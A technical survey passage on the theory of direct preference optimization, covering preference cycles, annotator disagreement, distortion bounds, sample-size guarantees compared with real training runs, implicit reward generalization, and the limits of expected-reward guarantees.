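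Consider two sets of preferences over a, b and c, with equal numbers of comparisons. The first is the example from the opening section, in which annotators prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). Its curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the second, annotators instead prefer c to a 73% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle and the curl is 3.

| Preferences | Curl | Best predictions for a–b, b–c and a–c | Excess loss that remains | Accuracy lost |
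|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent ranking | 1 | 66%, 66%, 80% | 0.011 | 0 |
| Cycle | 3 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.111 | 23 points |

Tripling the curl multiplies its square by nine and the remaining loss by about ten. This roughly matches the general result of Wills and colleagues, who prove that the unavoidable excess loss is at most a constant times the average squared curl and, if the preferences and scores are bounded, at least a smaller constant times it. In the first case the predictions are wrong but still rank every pair correctly, so the structural error does not affect choices between two responses.

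When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, and suboptimality in reward has no meaning. A common replacement for the optimal policy is the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. If ℓ(π, π′) is the probability that π beats π′ minus the probability that it loses, then the duality gap of π̂ is twice the largest value of ℓ(π, π̂) over opponents π. This gap is zero for a minimax winner.

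Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find a policy with a small duality gap. They construct two problems that share the same π_ref, and in each, a minimax winner is at most twice as likely as π_ref to give any response. For any number of comparisons, every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, even if it knows that the problem is one of these two.

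A small example shows why coverage of the winner is insufficient. Suppose π_ref gives a and b half the time each and never gives c, and annotators are evenly split between a and b. There are two possibilities for c:

- a beats c 75% of the time and c always beats b, so the minimax winner is always a.
- b beats c 75% of the time and c always beats a, so the minimax winner is always b.

The data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can hedge best by giving each response a third of the time. Some opponent then beats it 58% of the time, for a duality gap of 1/3. This problem could not arise under the Bradley-Terry model, because if a and b each beat the other half the time, c must do equally well against both.

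Huang and colleagues also give an iterative version of χPO for general preferences. It first fits a model of the win probabilities to the labelled comparisons. In each later round, it rewards a response according to its estimated margin over a response from the current policy, and fits the next policy to these rewards with χPO's implicit reward. The final policy is an average over all rounds. With n labelled and m unlabelled pairs, its duality gap is at most of order

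C_uni · ( V_max log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝓛|/δ)/√n ),

where |𝓛| is the number of candidate preference models. The coefficient C_uni is large if the data rarely pair the responses of the minimax winner with those of some other policy. A sharper version of the theorem requires only that, for any policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as the strongest one. In the example with c, no covered opponent does.

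### What DPO learns from annotators who disagree

Even if every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled preferences of annotators with different rewards usually do not. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study what DPO learns in this case. They take the average reward across annotators as the proper target, and argue that averaging, possibly with unequal weights, is the only way to combine rewards that gives a well-defined answer from comparisons.

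*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO with an unrestricted policy class has exactly one optimal policy for any table of win rates. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that this is the policy for which each response's predicted win rate against a random response from the data equals its true win rate. The predicted win rate rises with DPO's implicit reward, so the implicit reward ranks responses by how often they beat a random alternative, known in voting theory as the Borda count.

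The Borda count can rank responses differently from the average reward. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of annotator judge short, medium and long summaries.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

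Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. A type B annotator's strong preference for short summaries affects the Borda count little more than a moderate one would, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a reward difference of 3. With a uniform π_ref and β = 0.1, DPO's policy produces medium summaries 36% of the time, while the ideal policy for the average reward produces them less than 2% of the time. DPO's policy has an average reward of 1.21, slightly below π_ref's 1.22.

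The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the response DPO favors changes when the share of a third, irrelevant response rises from 2% to 4%. To see how common such changes are, they estimated group rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how alternatives are sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136.

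More data cannot correct this if the labels are anonymous. Suppose 20% of annotators prefer a to b by 5, and 80% prefer b to a by 0.5. Response a then wins almost exactly 50% of comparisons, although its average reward is higher by 0.6. If a and b swap places, b has the higher average reward, but the win rate barely changes. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such data.

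If the dataset links pairs of comparisons by the same person, a developer can estimate how much rewards vary between annotators and partly correct the DPO loss. If every type of annotator labels every pair, the developer can recover the ideal policy exactly by training only on the unanimous pairs, with the implicit reward difference multiplied by the number of types. This works because the odds that all types prefer a, given that they agree, are the product of their individual odds, which equals e raised to the sum of their reward differences.

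This wastes most of the data when annotators disagree strongly. For short and medium summaries in the table, the three types agree only 9% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that converges to the right policy has to discard every pair with a disagreement. A developer can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, but that takes more computation.

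In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three artificial types of annotator, training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. Getting unanimous labels meant sampling labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so this version also used far more labels.

### How much average welfare DPO can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst-case loss in average utility. They give each annotator a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and multiply differences in utility by R_max to get differences in reward. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of a policy trained on unlimited comparisons.

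If each annotator provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (R_max/2) · (1 + e^(−R_max)) / (1 − e^(−R_max)).

The unavoidable distortion, D, is 1.08 for R_max = 1 and 2.53 for R_max = 5. If nothing limits how far the policy can move from π_ref, DPO's distortion is at most D², which is 6.4 for R_max = 5. For large R_max, its worst-case distortion is at least about R_max, or roughly twice D.

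A limit on the KL divergence from π_ref can make the loss exponential in R_max. Following their construction, take R_max = 10 and three responses, a, b and c. Most annotators give c a utility of 1, a 0.1 and b 0, but one in 5,000 gives b a utility of 1 and the others 0. Against c, a wins 0.022% of the time and b wins 0.025%, because the few annotators who prefer b almost always choose it over c. If c appears in the data more than about 10,500 times as often as a and b together, these win rates determine the ranking, and DPO puts b above a. If π_ref almost never generates c, the KL limit leaves only a and b to choose from. DPO chooses b, whose average utility is about 1/500 that of a.

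Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure. It looks for a minimax winner among the policies within the KL limit, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D. The proof is short. A minimax winner wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility, U⋆. The sigmoid lies below a straight line in the two utilities, so the win rate of the minimax winner, whose average utility is U, satisfies

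½ ≤ win rate ≤ ½ + (R_max/4) · ( U − U⋆/D ).

Hence U is at least U⋆/D, which is 92% of the best average utility for R_max = 1 and 39% for R_max = 5.

The exponential example depends on c being extremely common in the data even though π_ref hardly ever produces it. When π_ref generates the compared responses, the only known lower bound on DPO's distortion is about R_max, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the true worst case is larger.

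## Checking the guarantees against real training

The examples so far used classes of about 1,000 policies. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has far more possible settings, and log|Π| can reach about 8.9 × 10¹⁰. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, a coverage coefficient of 10 and a target shortfall of 0.1, the χPO bound of Huang and colleagues then asks for

n = V_max² · e^(4R_max) · C · log(|Π|/δ) / ε² = 4 × 54.6 × 10 × 8.9 × 10¹⁰ / 0.01 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

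This ignores the theorem's unspecified constant. Using 3√C · ε_stat from the proof and inverting the sigmoid numerically gives about 4 × 10¹⁶, so the constant hardly matters here. The same calculation sets β to about 0.003, far below the usual 0.05 to 0.1.

The target is modest. Best-of-ten sampling draws ten responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest true reward. It produces no response more than ten times as often as π_ref does, so its coverage coefficient is at most 10. The guarantee would therefore establish that the trained policy is at most 0.1 worse than best-of-ten sampling.

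Xie and colleagues tested XPO with prompt sets labelled 20K for each of three rounds, or about 60,000 comparisons. The bound requires roughly 300 billion times as many. With two 200-token responses per comparison, that would be about 8 × 10¹⁸ tokens, whereas pre-training uses trillions of tokens.

### Smaller effective classes

log|Π| may greatly overstate what fine-tuning can do, because training starts from a capable model and changes it only slightly. Many developers also train only a low-rank update, which adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The next table applies the same formula to smaller classes, with δ = 0.05.

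| What training can change | log\|Π\| | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 billion weights | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| A low-rank update with 20 million weights | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4,096 weights in the last layer | 45,000 | 10 billion |
| A single 16-bit weight | 11 | 3 million |
| A choice between two fixed policies | 0.7 | 800,000 |

Even the last row exceeds 60,000. A smaller effective dimension would remove most of the gap, but the factors for reward range, coverage and accuracy are already too large for a dataset of that size. Shrinking the policy class also makes realizability less plausible, because a handful of weights is unlikely to express the ideal policy.

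Informative bounds exist for billion-parameter models trained in a different way, using automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a bound that replaces log|Π| with the number of bits B needed to write down the update that training found. Each possible update gets a share of the failure probability δ that roughly halves with every extra bit, so the penalty is small for an update with a short description, even if the search covered billions of alternatives.

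Sampling adds a complication, because the distribution of responses depends on the trained model. Zhu and colleagues rewrite token sampling as a fixed function of the prompt, the weights and random noise drawn in advance. The noise no longer depends on the model, and the usual argument applies. With m training prompts and k sampled responses to each, accuracy on new prompts is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than training accuracy minus

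(1 + 1/√k) · √( (B log 2 + 2 log B + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

With 10,000 prompts, 16 responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, this penalty is 8 percentage points for a 100-bit update. For an unrestricted update to 8 billion weights, it exceeds 100 percentage points, so the bound is uninformative.

To obtain short updates, Zhu and colleagues first train a strong teacher without restrictions. They then train a student with very few adjustable parameters to imitate it, and round those parameters. The students kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's and within 6% to 11% of the fine-tuned model's.

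This shows that a very small update can produce much of the gain from fine-tuning, but it does not give DPO a comparable guarantee. Zhu and colleagues can score the model's own responses, so their bound does not need a coverage coefficient or require inverting the sigmoid. Applied to a fixed preference dataset, the same technique would bound how well the model predicts preferences on new pairs, which is simpler to measure on a held-out dataset.

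### What a developer can measure

Some of the quantities in the theorems are visible in a training run, and others are only partly visible or not visible at all.

| Quantity | What a developer can obtain |
|---|---|
| Preference accuracy and loss | Direct estimates from held-out comparisons |
| ε_stat | A lower bound, from pairs with two independent labels |
| V_max | A lower bound, from sampled responses |
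| KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) | A direct estimate from sampled responses |
| Coverage of the trained policy | A lower bound, from the KL divergence |
| Coverage of the ideal policy | No direct estimate |
| True reward | Only substitutes, such as a reward model or an AI judge |

With 95% confidence, true accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below the accuracy measured on 10,000 held-out comparisons. This holds for a network of any size, because the held-out comparisons were not used in training.

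The loss alone is not enough to determine ε_stat, but a second label for each pair makes it possible to estimate a lower bound. Let y₁ and y₂ be two independent labels for the same pair, equal to 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. Let p be the true win probability and p̂ the model's prediction. The product (y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂) has expected value (p − p̂)². Because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, ε_stat is at least four times the root mean square of p − p̂ under the Bradley-Terry model. If the product averages 0.0025 across pairs, the root-mean-square error is 5 percentage points and ε_stat is at least 0.2. For evenly matched pairs, the standard error falls to half that average with about 40,000 pairs.

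Huang and colleagues point out that developers can measure V_max and control it by clipping. But a measurement covers only the responses sampled from one policy, and the theorem requires a limit that holds for every response and every policy in the class.

The KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of the average coverage coefficient, so the coefficient for π̂ is at least e^KL. When Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, the KL divergence reached 69.0. If π_ref generates the data, the coefficient is therefore at least 10²⁹. Even if the comparison policy's coefficient is only 10, the DPO bound multiplies ε_stat by at least 10¹⁵.

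The same measurement tests the assumption about V_max. At β = 0.05, which Huang and colleagues regard as standard, an average log-ratio of 69 means some implicit reward differences are at least 3.4. For χPO at this β, V_max = 2 implies a KL divergence below 3.7, so a higher measured value would rule out V_max = 2.

### How well the implicit reward ranks new pairs

The theory relies on accurate reward differences, so ranking accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is a useful test. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with a separately trained reward model. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

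Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why implicit rewards often do worse than explicit ones. They trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward was more often the better one on ordinary test pairs and on pairs with paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which differ in subject from the training data, the implicit reward did about as well or better.

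They explain this by how each reward changes during training. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response. A response and its paraphrase usually have similar representations, so raising the reward of one tends to raise the other's. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probability ratios for particular tokens. Raising the probability of one word leaves less for the alternatives at that position, including synonyms, so the reward of a paraphrase may stay the same or even fall.

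Razin and colleagues also prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin m while the probability of generating a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(m/β). With m = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so if π_ref is correct once in a trillion attempts, a policy with perfect ranking accuracy may still be correct only once in 45 million. They therefore reject the more familiar explanation that the implicit reward performs worse because its model has to generate good responses as well as recognise them.

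An experiment with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model shows the same thing. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On held-out graphs, the implicit reward had a preference accuracy of 99.3% and the explicit reward 98.0%, but the model generated no correct cycles.

More recent figures come from *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO, an openly released model, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly. A released DPO model can therefore rank unfamiliar preferences only slightly better than chance, which is 50%. The explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reached 70.0%, but the two models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO.

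### Tests of the qualitative predictions

A bound can still be used to predict what makes training fail, even when its numerical values are useless. Experiments from 2024 tested three such predictions on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Song and colleagues predicted that DPO would benefit from a KL penalty estimated on the policy's own responses, which HyPO adds. They trained each model for one pass through the TL;DR summarisation dataset, with three random seeds, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

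| Model | Method | Win rate | KL to π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

KL divergence is expected to fall because HyPO penalises it directly. The higher win rates are better evidence that DPO had moved too far from π_ref. But a KL divergence of 49 still implies a coverage coefficient of at least 10²¹, so the theorem does not explain why HyPO's policy is good.

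In a second test, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

Huang and colleagues tested whether χPO is less sensitive than DPO to a weak penalty and to long training. They used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarisation task, with GPT-4o as the judge.

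| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. At β = 0.005, DPO collapses but χPO does not. This fits the theory, which predicts that a weak KL penalty lets the policy exploit errors in ways the χ² penalty would prevent. But χPO's penalty is stronger than DPO's at the same β, so the table shows that χPO is easier to tune and gives little evidence that a well-tuned χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

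Xie and colleagues tested deliberate exploration with Llama-3-8B by comparing XPO with the same procedure without its optimism term. They ran three rounds, each with a large batch of preference comparisons.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Iterative DPO, round 1 | XPO, round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 3 | XPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 9.1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
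| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

XPO starts slightly behind and finishes slightly ahead, as one would expect if the benefits of exploration come later. But Xie and colleagues warn that results on the chat benchmarks can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, which is more than the final difference. Another model, trained with heuristic exploration and four times as many generated responses, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, ahead of XPO on one benchmark and behind on the other. Three rounds are also too few to show much about how error falls with the number of rounds.

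Fewer experiments have tested the dependence on reward range. In their comparison of DPO with RLHF, Shi and colleagues prove that with a suitable sampler the gradient of online DPO approximates that of the regularised objective, with an error that can grow with the range of rewards. They multiplied the rewards in a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 experiment by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF had a clear advantage at the largest multiplier. This agrees with the direction of the theory but does not test the exponential factor in the sample-size bounds.

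### Training that stops before the minimum

Most of the theorems assume that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, whereas real training takes a limited number of gradient steps. The likelihood argument can accommodate this. Suppose the trained policy's average training loss exceeds the ideal policy's by at most ρ. The same use of Markov's inequality then gives

H²(π̂) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n + ρ.

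For R_max = 1 and V_max = 2, the multiplier is 27, so a ρ of 0.01 adds 0.27 to the bound on ε_stat². The bound on ε_stat is then at least 0.52, so even a small optimisation error makes it much looser.

If the network can memorise its labels, its training loss may fall below the ideal policy's early on and continue towards zero. Every policy from that point onwards satisfies the condition with ρ = 0 and gets the same guarantee, but these policies can differ greatly in quality. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, DPO's win rate at β = 0.05 fell from 55.8% after one epoch to 38.0% after four. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO with token-level rewards, reports that fully minimising the loss often produces degenerate policies. SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference policy, had win rates of only 4.6% and 2.4% on two measures when trained to convergence, while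 DPO had 30.7% and 17.9%.

Convergence theory addresses how quickly gradient descent reaches the minimum. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* proves that, under realizability, the error in DPO training shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, and that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones. The factor depends on the prompts' embeddings and on the comparison graph, in which each response is a point and each compared pair is a line. The relevant properties of the graph are the largest number of lines at any point and the algebraic connectivity, which measures how well the lines tie the points together. For ten responses, the connectivity is about 0.1 if they are compared only in a chain and 10 if every pair is compared. A developer could use this to choose which pairs to label. The result does not explain why stopping early helps,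 because in its setting approaching the minimum brings the policy closer to the truth.

In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) instead analyse a policy after a finite amount of training. They consider single-token responses, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether a statement fits a given personality, and train only the last layer. Prompts fall into K pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept, with Q training examples per cluster.

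In this model, two factors determine how much one training example changes the implicit reward difference on another. One is how far the examples share the same preferred and rejected tokens, and the other is how similar their prompts' embeddings are. If the clusters are tight and different concepts point in different directions, examples of the same concept reinforce one another and others barely interfere. Im and Li follow training until every implicit reward difference on the training data lies between 0.03 and 1.1. With high probability, the fraction of new pairs ranked wrongly is then at most

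2KQ² · e^(−Q^(1/4)/6).

For one concept, this falls below 1 only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. Im and Li use a dataset of personality statements with 500 examples on each side of a concept, for which the formula gives about 230,000. They also provide a tighter version of the formula. Each cluster's spread must also be at most 1/(4√Q), so the allowed clusters become narrower as the dataset grows.

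The qualitative predictions match experiments better. Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of a Llama-2 model on 1 to 16 personality traits. As predicted, the implicit reward differences grew more slowly when there were more traits, on both training and test data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) extends the analysis to noisy labels and other preference losses. Both papers bound ranking errors on prompts like those in training, so neither establishes how good the policy's own responses are.

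### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that annotators preferred. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the log-probability of preferred responses rose slowly and then fell during training, while that of rejected responses fell throughout. The loss can improve even as this happens, as it did for π₂ in the opening section.

Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. For any policy π, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π_ref equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If both responses in each pair come from π_ref, this is the average change in log-probability over preferred and rejected responses together, so preferred responses can gain on average only if rejected ones lose at least as much.

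An earlier explanation, which Song and colleagues attribute to a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others, assumes that π_ref has the same distribution as the preferred responses alone. Under that assumption, the average log-probability of preferred responses must fall whenever the policy changes. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic that π_ref resembles the source of both preferred and rejected responses, in which case the log-probability of preferred responses can rise.

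Several groups blame pairs whose two responses are very similar. A small log-linear example shows how this can happen. Three responses start with equal probability, and each has two features. One gradient step on a comparison moves the weights in the direction of the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's.

| Response | Features | Change if the rejected response is (1, 0) | Change if the rejected response is (−1, 0) |
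|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 0.1) | −0.03 | +1.97 |
| Rejected | as in the column heading | −0.04 | −2.04 |
| Not in the comparison | (0, 1) | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The changes are in log-probability, up to a common factor. When the two compared responses are similar, the step acts only on the second feature, which the preferred response barely has. The response outside the comparison has much more of that feature, so its probability rises and the probabilities of both compared responses fall. When the compared responses are dissimilar, the preferred response gains probability.

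*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the competing explanations. Besides similar pairs, they include the initial model, limited model capacity, interference between training examples, and a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely response moves its probability mainly to the most likely one. It cites evidence that similar pairs contribute more than others. These mechanisms can operate together, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

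*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single gradient step makes a response more likely if its true win probability exceeds the one the current policy implies, and less likely if it falls short. A response that won its only comparison by luck can therefore lose probability. In this analysis, a response that never appears in the data keeps its probability, so the condition describes how probability moves among the responses that do appear.

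Measurements reported in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) show that probability does shift towards responses outside the training distribution in real networks. Whether this is harmful depends on what those responses are. The best response gained probability in Song and colleagues' simulation with shared features, but a bad response gained probability in Huang and colleagues' four-response example. Both cases look the same in a plot of training probabilities, so a developer has to sample from the policy and judge the responses.

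The risk is greatest where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both tend to approach zero, and looks for penalties that prevent this while keeping a DPO-style loss.

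### From expected reward to aligned behaviour

Even without these difficulties, a theorem guaranteeing an expected reward within 0.1 of the best possible would apply only to the reward that explains the labels, which may differ from what people want even if the annotators all agree. For example, suppose annotators cannot check a technical claim and slightly favour a confident wrong answer, with reward 0.8, over a hesitant correct one, with reward 0.6. If π_ref gives both equally often and β = 0.1, the ideal regularised policy gives the wrong answer 88% of the time, and more comparisons bring the trained policy closer to that figure.

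The guarantee is also an average over prompts like those in training. Suppose medical questions make up 0.1% of the training prompts and the policy gets the worst possible reward on all of them. With R_max = 1, this adds at most 0.001 to the shortfall. If a hospital deploys the model and half of its prompts are medical, the same failure can add as much as 0.5. When no prompt is more than W times as common in deployment as in training, the shortfall relative to the best response for each prompt grows by a factor of at most W. If deployment includes a kind of prompt that never appeared in training, no finite W exists. Testing on labelled examples from the new setting avoids this problem, but only for settings that the developer anticipates.

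A high average reward does not rule out failures on familiar prompts either. If expected reward is within 0.1 of the reward for the best response to each prompt, as many as one response in five could still fall short by 0.5. When R_max = 1, a disastrous response that occurs once in 10,000 times lowers expected reward by at most 0.0001. Ruling it out with this kind of bound would require a target shortfall ε 1,000 times smaller than 0.1, and therefore a million times as many comparisons, because the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε².

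Giving disasters a much lower reward does not solve the problem, because a wider reward range increases the exponential factor in the bound. Also, two responses with rewards 5 and 10 below that of a good response lose to it 99.3% and 99.995% of the time, and a few hundred comparisons cannot reliably tell them apart.

Direct testing takes less effort for failures that a developer can recognise. If 30,000 sampled responses contain no disaster, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That conclusion applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Even at that rate, a model that receives a million prompts a day could fail up to 100 times a day.
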